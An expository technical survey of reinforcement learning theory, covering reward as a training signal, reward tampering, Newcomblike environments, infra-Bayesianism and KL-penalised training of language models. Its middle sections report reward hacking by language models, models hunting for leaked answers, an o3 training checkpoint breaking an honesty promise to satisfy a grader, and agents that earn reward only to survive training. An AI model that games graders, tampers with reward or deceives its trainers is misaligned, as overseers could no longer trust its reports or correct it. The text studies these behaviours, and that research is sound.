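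The agent receives a goal along with its history and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Nothing else about its training or internal design matters. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's policy, then

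|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For δ = 0.1 and a true probability of ½, the error is at most about 0.11 for n = 51 and about 0.011 for n = 5,001. Even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.032 for n = 5,001. The error can be larger relative to the probability when events are rare. For P = 0.001 and n = 51, the bound is nearly seven times the probability, so an agent can be competent at this depth without an accurate estimate of how rare the event is.

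The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose someone wants to learn the wear probability from the operator's choices. The operator must run a good machine ten times, repairing it whenever it wears out. With the first action, the operator bets either that the machine will wear out at most r times or that it will wear out more than r times, and succeeds if the bet is right. If the true probability is ½, the chance of at most four wear-outs is 0.38 and the chance of at most five is 0.62, so an optimal operator bets on "more than r" up to r = 4 and on "at most r" from r = 5. An observer who sees the switch at 5 can conclude that the wear probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

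The switch point is less exact when the operator is imperfect. With δ = ½, betting on the less likely side is good enough at r = 4 and r = 5, but doing so at r = 3 or r = 6 would fail too often. The switch must still appear somewhere from 4 to 6, and a longer series of runs narrows the range of probabilities consistent with it.

The argument requires goals that extend beyond the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely that action is to work.

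They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's worst-case bound uninformative. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is true of the information that a general agent must have, but a model-free training method can still produce such an agent. If it does, the theorem implies that training has put a model into the policy. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and it doesn't cover environments with irreversible mistakes or changing probabilities, which include most environments outside controlled settings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability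 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden states and randomized policies.

### How much a single policy reveals

The wear-probability example suggests the more modest question of how much one optimal policy for one reward reveals about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) answered this in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* for an environment with n states and m actions. They assumed no prior knowledge of the environment, meaning that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. Learning which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal for a known reward over states then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, as long as the reward isn't the same in every state. The result holds for discounted returns and long-run averages, and for finite sums under mild conditions.

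The proof needs two facts. Environments with more than one optimal policy have zero volume in the space of all environments, and each policy is optimal in an equal share of that space. The shares are equal because, for any two policies, we can exchange the effects of their two actions in every state where they differ. This turns any environment in which the first policy is optimal into one in which the second is, and it preserves volume. There are mⁿ policies, so learning which one is optimal narrows the space to 1/mⁿ of its size, which gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

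An environment with two states and two actions gives 2 bits of information. One with 100 states and two actions gives 100 bits, but it has 19,800 independent transition probabilities, so this is about one bit for every 200 of them. An agent that is perfect at one task may therefore contain very little information about its environment.

The figure is also the most anyone could learn from such a policy, because a table with n entries and m choices for each can't hold more information. The figure depends on a prior under which the actions are interchangeable. In real environments, people usually have some idea what each action does before they see the policy, so they learn less from it.

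In their result about power, Turner and colleagues fix the environment, vary the reward, and find that some policies are optimal far more often than others. Harwood and colleagues find that all policies are optimal equally often when the reward is fixed and the environment varies. Both results are correct, but neither estimates what a training run will produce.

### Reward as a training signal

Alexander Turner, the first author of the power theorem, later criticized applying such results to trained systems. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward shapes a policy during training without becoming the policy's goal. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

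Policy gradient methods use reward only to compute the return, which scales updates to the policy. The policy maps states to actions and need not represent reward. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to the bin. A robot that later works out what the button does has no obvious reason to seize it, because training never strengthened a tendency to pursue button presses.

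This is consistent with the convergence theorem for Q-learning because, as Turner points out, such theorems require more thorough exploration than any sensible agent does in the real world. A small calculation supports the point. Suppose the robot presses its own button with probability q, and one parameter controls q through the S-shaped logistic function. The expected gradient is then q(1 − q) times the extra reward. At q = 10⁻⁶, the gradient is about a millionth of the extra reward, and the robot has only about a 10% chance of pressing the button even once in 100,000 trials.

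Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects.

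In experiments published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

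More training on the original levels could not have corrected the agent, because running to the end earned the same reward as going for the coin. If one level in fifty had put the coin somewhere else, and a runner missed it half the time, the runner would have earned 1% less than a coin collector. Training could then have favored collecting the coin, but only through that small difference in reward. The experiment supports Turner's claim about correlates of reward. It has less bearing on agents that understand how they are trained, since the CoinRun agent had no notion of reward that training could have strengthened.

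### The reply from selection

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the main counterargument in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, and gradient descent will favour whichever does better. Limited exploration protects the intended motive only if reward and task completion agree perfectly in practice, which Christiano considered an extremely strong condition. For example, if an automatic test rejects the right answer in one task out of fifty, a model that aims only for correct answers can earn at most 98% of the reward, while one that tracks what the test accepts can earn all of it.

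This reply applies even if the agent never stumbles on a reward button, because the agent needs only a general idea of what gets rewarded, which it uses in many small decisions. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, objected in the same discussion that other pressures in training might outweigh a slight advantage in reward, and that an agent that already cares about a task might avoid experiences that would change its motives.

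*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) puts both positions into one framework. A pattern of thought gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. In a simple version of the model, at least three kinds of agent earn the maximum reward:

- an agent that wants reward, or something very close to it;
- an agent with some unrelated long-term goal, which earns reward in order to survive training;
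- an agent with a patchwork of narrow motives that together produce the right behaviour.

Reward alone can't distinguish these agents, so the outcome depends on what training makes easy to learn. Varied tasks make the patchwork of habits less likely, because when a model has no habit for a new kind of task but can guess what will score well, training strengthens the guess and the general motive behind it. However, many current models finish training without ever trying exploits that would have earned reward, so their behaviour stays close to what they learned from human text. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that the framework omits how a system's own reflection may affect its motives.

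Turner limited the argument to policy gradient methods and granted that AIXI, which plans explicitly for reward, is different. But Richens and colleagues mention evidence that some networks trained by model-free methods learn to plan, so the boundary between the two cases isn't firm.

### Two meanings of reward

If an agent does plan for reward, its behavior depends on what "reward" means, which the definitions leave ambiguous. In an MDP, reward is a function of states and actions, but in a physical system it is also a signal, such as a number in a computer's memory, that an agent inside the world may be able to change. Interfering with the process that produces the signal is called *reward tampering*.

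In the workshop, this distinction determines whether the operator tampers with the ledger. Suppose the reward is whatever the ledger records, and the operator can spend a day, while a good machine stands idle, altering the ledger so that it records 100 every day from then on. If the operator plans to maximise future ledger entries, tampering is worth 0.9 × 100/(1 − 0.9) = 900, against 13.79 for honest work. If the operator instead judges predicted futures by the present reward function, which is based on having good machines and not on ledger entries, tampering only wastes a day. It is then worth 0.9 × 13.79 = 12.41, so the operator leaves the ledger alone.

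Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues analysed this difference in 2021 using diagrams of cause and effect. They proposed agents of the second kind, which evaluate plans with their current reward function. This removes the incentive to rewrite the function to collect more reward. It may add an incentive to protect the function, even from designers who want to correct it, unless the agent plans as though the function will never change. The agent can also still collect more reward by feeding a sound reward function false information, for instance by covering a sensor.

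The solution assumes that the agent has the reward function. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne considered what happens when an advanced agent has to learn from experience what its reward depends on. All the operator's data so far fit both the hypothesis that reward depends on the machine's output and the hypothesis that it depends on the ledger entries. Only an intervention can separate the two, and the value of that information gives the operator a reason to intervene. With the numbers above, tampering is the better choice if the ledger hypothesis has a probability above about 0.16%.

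Cohen and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably interfere with its reward, and that the results could be catastrophic if people tried to stop it. Their argument assumes an agent that plans far ahead, forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, can experiment without giving up much, and has no strong built-in preference for the innocent hypothesis. Turner's objection is to the premise that training produces such a planner. By 2026, researchers could test parts of that premise on language models.

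### Language models and their graders

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. The *grader* is never perfect, and models often find ways to score well without doing the task.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models with access to tools did this. Rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained heavily by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares the 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the exploits, but it covers only one family of models on one benchmark. The survey also warns against pooling rates from different tests, since they depend on what each test allows a model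 to do.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain answers to hard programming problems instead of working them out, although the experimenters had closed off the usual sources. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The paper interprets them as a shortcut that models learned when training environments leaked answers, and that they kept trying when it no longer worked. This interpretation fits Turner's account well, since training would have strengthened a habit that persisted after it stopped being rewarded. But a model that aimed only to maximize its score might also look for leaks if it didn't know they were gone.

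Counting exploits can't show whether a model seeks reward, because different motives produce the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether their behaviour changed to match. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and the developer's leadership wanted the opposite. The other set swapped the two preferences. The documents had to set the grader against the leadership because a helpful model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that users want it too.

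In the most striking test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to an early and a late stage of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
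|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 70 |

The late figure of 87% was close to the model's rate before it read any of the documents, so the model had already been acting roughly as if the grader rewarded finishing at any cost. In 14 coding evaluations about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the model also sided with the grader more often, on average, as training went on. Its preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b. A version trained to exploit its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

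This is better evidence for Christiano's reply than any count of exploits, because new beliefs about the grader should have made little difference if training had merely strengthened habits of finishing tasks. It also shows that Turner's argument needs revision for language models. A robot starts training with no concept of reward, but a language model has already learned about graders and rewards from text, so training can strengthen thoughts about them. Turner had noted that pretraining might affect the argument but did not analyse that case.

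The evidence is limited because it comes mostly from coding tasks and unfinished versions of one model. Invented documents may also make one authority more vivid than another in ways the experimenters didn't intend. The models were choosing what to submit to a grader, which is very different from seizing control of the reward signal. The method also can't identify the final motive, because a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained would change their behaviour in the same way when their beliefs about the grader changed.

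## Environments that respond to the agent's policy, from 2021

Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. People, firms and programs can also form expectations about an agent and act on them before the agent does anything. An MDP does not account for such expectations, because its transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), depend on the action the agent takes and not on how likely the agent was to take it.

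*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how this can mislead a designer. A self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving gets better results. The company then makes all its cars careful. Other drivers find out and start cutting in, so journeys take longer and some of the safety gain disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effect of careful actions, but not of a careful policy that other drivers know about and respond to.

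### Newcomb's problem as a learning task

The standard example of such an environment is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty.

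Suppose an agent plays many rounds and takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p but not how the agent's random choice will turn out, so it fills the opaque box with probability p, independently of the action. The expected rewards are

one box: 1,000,000p

both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 at every p. But the policy as a whole earns

J(p) = p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000 + 999,000p,

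which is highest at p = 1. A Q-learner compares the two actions at its current p, finds that taking both boxes pays more, and lowers p. The same comparison then favours both boxes again, until the agent earns about 1,000 a round instead of 1,000,000. The drift is slow at first, because at p = ½ the agent needs about 500,000 trials of each action before the typical error in the difference falls to 1,000.

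Policy gradient methods push the policy in the same direction. Their derivation assumes that the environment's probabilities don't depend on the policy and so drops them from the gradient, but here they do depend on it. The usual formula gives a slope of −1,000, the difference in payoff between the two actions, while the true slope of J is +999,000.

The result changes if the predictor foresees the action itself. Taking one box then always pays 1,000,000 and taking both always pays 1,000, so the problem is an ordinary MDP and a Q-learner learns to take one box. It still learns this if the predictor is right only 50.1% of the time. Bell and colleagues consider the version with p more realistic for AI, since a program can choose pseudo-randomly while someone with its source code can still work out its probabilities.

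Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to take both boxes once the predictor has filled the opaque one or left it empty. The question is easier for a designer who chooses the policy before the predictor looks at it, because p = 1 earns more.

### What value learners can converge to

Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process* as an MDP in which the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a, π) and rewards r(s, a, π) may depend on the policy π as well as on the state and action. Both are defined even for actions that π never takes. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study a similar setting, in which the environment can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done.

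The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return once the environment has responded to it. Bellman's optimality equation no longer identifies this policy, because changing the action in one state may change the probabilities in every other state.

Value learners look for a *ratifiable* policy instead. Let q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π, in the environment that π produces. The policy π is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest q in its state. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

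Bell and colleagues proved that if a value learner's policy converges, its limit is ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The proof assumes that the learner's values become accurate in the limit and that it ends up choosing the actions with the highest values. If the limiting policy took an inferior action, that action's value would eventually fall below another's, and the learner would stop choosing it. Q-learning meets these conditions if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner never stops exploring and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

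Endless exploration can therefore rule out the best policy here, although it guarantees the best policy in an MDP. An agent that takes one box and never tries taking both can keep earning 1,000,000 because it never discovers the extra 1,000. Without endless exploration, the policy the agent converges to only has to meet the weaker condition that all the actions it takes are equally good, which every deterministic policy does.

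Some ratifiable policies are also optimal. In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death has chosen a city by predicting the traveller's policy. If survival is worth 10, any fixed choice earns 0 and tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average. The coin toss is the only optimal policy and the only ratifiable one, whereas an MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. An *ε-greedy* learner, which takes the best-looking action except for occasional random trials, can't converge here because it can't converge to a fair coin toss. A *softmax* learner, which gives better-looking actions a higher probability, converged reliably in simulations of a similar problem when it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

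Every Newcomblike process that responds continuously to the policy has a ratifiable policy, but some have none that a learner can reach. Bell and colleagues built a *Repellor Problem* with three actions, in which the only ratifiable policy chooses all three equally often. Near this even mix, each action's reward rises with how often the agent chooses it, so a small imbalance grows. Further away, each action's reward rises with how often the agent chooses the next action in a cycle, so favouring one action makes another better. They proved that even a softmax learner that cools slowly almost surely never settles.

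### Comparing whole policies

Research on machine learning models that influence their own data found the same gap between fitting one's environment and doing best. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model, once in use, would do better on the data it produced. By these definitions, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is stable and taking only one is optimal.

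A version of their coin example shows how the two can differ. A forecaster gives an event the probability ½ + θ, and the forecast then changes the event's true probability to ½ + 0.2 + 0.25θ. Retraining on the latest data replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.25θ. Each retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point by a factor of four, much as value iteration shrinks errors, and θ settles at 0.267. The forecast is then 76.7%, which matches the event's true probability.

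But the average squared error is smallest at θ = 0.4, where the forecaster predicts 90% and the event happens 80% of the time. This forecast is too high, but it makes the event easier to predict, and the error falls from 0.179 to 0.170. The loss can be much larger when the effects are stronger, so Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, search for the optimum directly, under conditions that make the problem convex.

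Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't respond too sharply to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that if any of these conditions fails, retraining isn't guaranteed to reach even a stable point.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the idea to policies that change both rewards and transition probabilities. It proved that repeated retraining with an added regularising term reaches a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first polynomial-time method for reaching an optimal policy. The method tries slightly different policies and compares their returns. In Newcomb's problem, where p is the probability of taking one box, p = 0.5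 earns 500,500 a round and p = 0.6 earns 600,400, so the comparison favours taking one box. The guarantee requires a smooth response and a bonus for random behaviour large enough to outweigh the environment's response, so the policy is optimal for the return plus that bonus.

Optimal control can therefore still describe an environment that responds to the policy, if the designer treats the choice of a policy as the action and the environment's response as a consequence of it. But this gives up much of what made the framework practical, because the designer can no longer assemble the best policy from separate choices in each state. The designer has to try out whole policies instead, and each trial has to last until other people have noticed the new policy and adjusted to it.

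An agent can also switch at random between policies. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) proved that a simple learning rule can always find a locally stable mixture of policies, even if the environment responds abruptly. Local stability means that no change of behaviour looks worthwhile when states are weighted by how often the agent's current policies visit them. But a different policy might visit other states. Mandal gives an environment in which a locally stable mixture exists, yet some other policy beats every mixture by at least a fixed amount, even if the environment does not respond to that policy.

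### When the environment is made of other players

If the responses come from agents with goals of their own, they may be predictable from game theory without any trials. The interaction between a car company and the drivers around its cars resembles a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a policy and followers choose their best reply. If an agent plays a symmetric game against a copy that follows the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when the two policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could gain by changing alone.

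A learner can still settle on a poor equilibrium. Suppose two copies each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A is ratifiable, but so is always choosing B, even though it earns less, because a player who tries A alone gets nothing.

Game theory usually assumes that the other players choose their best replies. Bell and colleagues doubt that drivers do this, because they probably don't reason rationally about rare crashes and have only a rough idea of a car's policy. A Newcomblike process allows any response, rational or not, but someone then has to find out what that response is.

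A common shortcut is to treat the other players as part of the environment and apply an ordinary learning algorithm. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that this gives an exact MDP when the other players' policies are fixed, but fails when those players are also learning. Players who learn at the same time change one another's transition probabilities, so each adapts to an environment that has already changed.

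### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent needs to know about the other players to use game theory, and it needs trials to compare policies. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* for agents that may be able to describe only part of their environment. In a world that contains other agents as complex as themselves, such agents can't assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among their hypotheses.

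An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, unlike an ordinary Bayesian one, need not give a probability to everything that could happen. For example, "the machine wears out with a probability between ¼ and ½, which may change every day" describes a set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected return over the set and chooses the policy with the highest score.

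Learning from observations is then harder than it looks. Suppose a warning light comes on half the time, and the operator doesn't know whether it means the machine is ready or blocked. Running a ready machine pays 4, running a blocked one pays 0, and renting the machine out for the day always pays 1. The best plan is to run the machine whatever the light shows, because under either hypothesis this earns 4 half the time, an average of 2.

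Now suppose the light comes on. An operator who updates each hypothesis separately by Bayes' rule finds that running could pay 0 and renting pays 1, so the operator rents. The operator also rents when the light stays off, and therefore abandons the plan every morning and earns 1 instead of 2.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping credit for what would have happened otherwise. After an observation, each hypothesis has the value

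λ × (expected return from here) + b,

where λ is the probability it gave to the observation and b is the expected return it assigned to the branches that did not occur. When the light is on, λ is ½ for both hypotheses. Running with the light off would have paid 0 if "on" means ready and 4 if "on" means blocked, so b is 0 for the first hypothesis and 2 for the second.

| Choice when the light is on | "On" means ready | "On" means blocked | Worst case |
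|---|---|---|---|
| Run, without credit | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rent out, without credit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run, with credit | ½ × 4 + 0 = 2 | ½ × 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Rent out, with credit | ½ × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | ½ × 1 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 |

With the credit, the operator keeps to the original plan. Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice are older than this theory. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy names four new contributions: the mathematical form of these sets, work on the update rule, the link to reinforcement learning and its regret bounds, and the application to Newcomb's problem.

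*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part of an introduction by Brittany Gelb, puts the predicted policy into the hidden state and leaves completely open which policy it is. If the agent acts against the prediction, the model treats that branch as a contradiction and assigns it no loss, so a wrong prediction can never be the worst case. In Newcomb's problem, the worst case is then $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. An agent with this hypothesis must learn to take one box to have low regret over many rounds.

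The method fails when the prediction is about what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent to take just that box when it is full. In the worst case, the predictor expects the agent to take both, so it leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it cannot contradict the prediction. If the predictor sometimes fills the box anyway, contradictions arise over many rounds, and the agent's average loss approaches the optimum.

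### A working infra-Bayesian agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It stores only the extreme points of each set, since the worst case always occurs at one of them. When they gave it a single point and ordinary probabilities, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

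In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes held $1 and $10. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, the optimal threshold. But it knew all the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it scored whole policies, which an agent can do without a worst-case rule.

Another test offered two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, and an adversary might choose them. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm gave more reward for a long time. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain that each arm's probability was at a particular end of its range, so some chose the first arm. Aryal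 and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second.

The most informative test was a *trap bandit*. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which arm was which. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was better, but not to whether the world was risky. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always took the action with the highest expected reward.

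| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds its median regret was 99 times as high, because it used what it learned about the better arm to avoid that arm.

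None of these tasks has states that change with the agent's actions, so the agent never has to plan. The theory does cover planning. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes MDPs whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a set, and gives regret bounds and an algorithm for finite horizons. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step problems and large hypothesis spaces to future work.

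### Is the worst case too cautious?

The mostly safe worlds support the objection to worst-case choice. An agent that prepares for the worst gives up a lot when the worst is unlikely, and almost any action could end in disaster under some hypothesis.

Infra-Bayesians reply that the agent is pessimistic only within each hypothesis. It can still assign ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses, so an unlikely danger gets little weight. If disaster follows under some hypothesis whatever the agent does, that hypothesis doesn't affect its choice of policy, because it changes every policy's score equally. The agent in the trap bandit was so cautious because its designers hadn't specified how probable the risky worlds were.

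This answers the objection that the theory must make an agent too afraid to act, but it leaves the designer with a difficult choice. The trap bandit's results imply that the better arm lost the agent 1,000 about once in a hundred pulls. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would then avoid it if it put the probability of a risky world above 4%. The agent that assigned no probability therefore behaved like one that assigned more than 4%, and whether that is sensible depends on how common risky worlds are. The guarantee also requires the true environment to be in the set, so the theory weakens the assumption of realizability without removing it.

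## Language-model agents as control problems, from 2022

A language model that answers a single question has a far simpler environment than a self-driving car, which is surrounded by drivers who may adjust to its policy. The only change in the model's environment is that the text gets longer with each word. Reinforcement learning became a standard part of training such models in 2022, when OpenAI released InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. To apply it, developers had to treat writing as a sequence of decisions.

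### Writing as an MDP

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, set out the usual formulation. The state is the user's prompt followed by everything the model has written so far. Each action selects the next token from a fixed vocabulary, and the transition adds it to the text. The reward is zero until the answer is complete. A program might then check a mathematical answer and give 1 if it is correct.

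Formally, this is about as easy as a control problem can be. The transitions are certain and known, so there is no model to estimate. The text contains its own history, so the Markov condition holds automatically. A trainer can also return to any state by copying the text and continuing it differently, which is impossible with a worn machine. Because the transitions are certain, the best fixed sequence of actions does as well as the best policy that reacts to each state. Without discounting, the optimal value of an unfinished text is the reward of the best answer that starts with it.

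The problem is difficult because it is so large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10²⁰ states in backgammon. The text only grows, so no state recurs within an answer, and a table of values would be useless. The model has to generalize from each text to similar ones. It also gets only one reward for a thousand token choices, and basic policy gradient methods give every token in a successful answer the same credit, including the useless ones.

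### A penalty for leaving the original model

In 2022 the reward usually came from a second network, trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Its predictions were reliable only for text similar to what people had judged, so maximising them without limit could produce strange answers with high scores. Developers therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model moved away from the original.

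Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

Finding the best π takes no calculus. Define

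π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π\*(y)].

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the sum is now the divergence from π\*, which is smallest when π = π\*. The best policy therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β).

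Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | Original probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 5 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 64.0% | 35.3% | 0.03% |
| B | 20% | 1 | 22.3% | 27.4% | 1.3% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 13.6% | 37.3% | 98.6% |

For β = 1, the three products are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the probabilities in the table. This policy has a penalised score of log 1.98, or 0.68. The unchanged model scores 0.40. Always giving answer C scores −0.30, because the penalty, log 10, is larger than the reward, 2.

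An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the optimal policy here is random because the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities and not just on the answer it gives. Training can also do little to raise the probability of answers the original model almost never gives. An answer with an original probability of one in a billion needs a reward about 21β higher than a common answer's to become equally likely, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

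In the rearranged equation, log Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so the difference in their rewards depends only on the two models' probabilities. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, uses this to train a model on pairs of answers that people have compared, without a separate reward network.

### Control as inference

The formula for π\* is Bayes' rule with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Control theorists found this connection well before anyone used it to train a language model. In 2005 Kappen showed that, for a class of continuous problems with random disturbances, a change of variable makes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation linear. Its solution is an average over the random paths the system would follow without control, with more weight on paths with higher reward. Emanuel Todorov did the same in 2006 for MDPs in which the controller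 sets the probabilities of the next state directly and is penalized for their divergence from the system's natural behaviour.

For text, Todorov's change of variable is z(s) = exp(V(s)/β), where V(s) is the best penalised score that the model can still get from the unfinished text s. The Bellman equation becomes

z(s) = Σ π₀(a | s) z(sa),

where sa is the text s followed by token a, and z is exp(r/β) for a finished answer. The "max" has disappeared. The best probability for the next token is π₀(a | s) z(sa)/z(s). In the example with β = 1, suppose that B and C begin with "yes" and A with "no". After "yes", the original model gives B two times in three and C one time in three, so z(yes) = ⅔ × 2.72 + ⅓ × 7.39 = 4.28. At the start z is 1.98, so the best probability of "yes" is 0.3 × 4.28/1.98 = 0.647, which matches the combined probability of B and C in the table.

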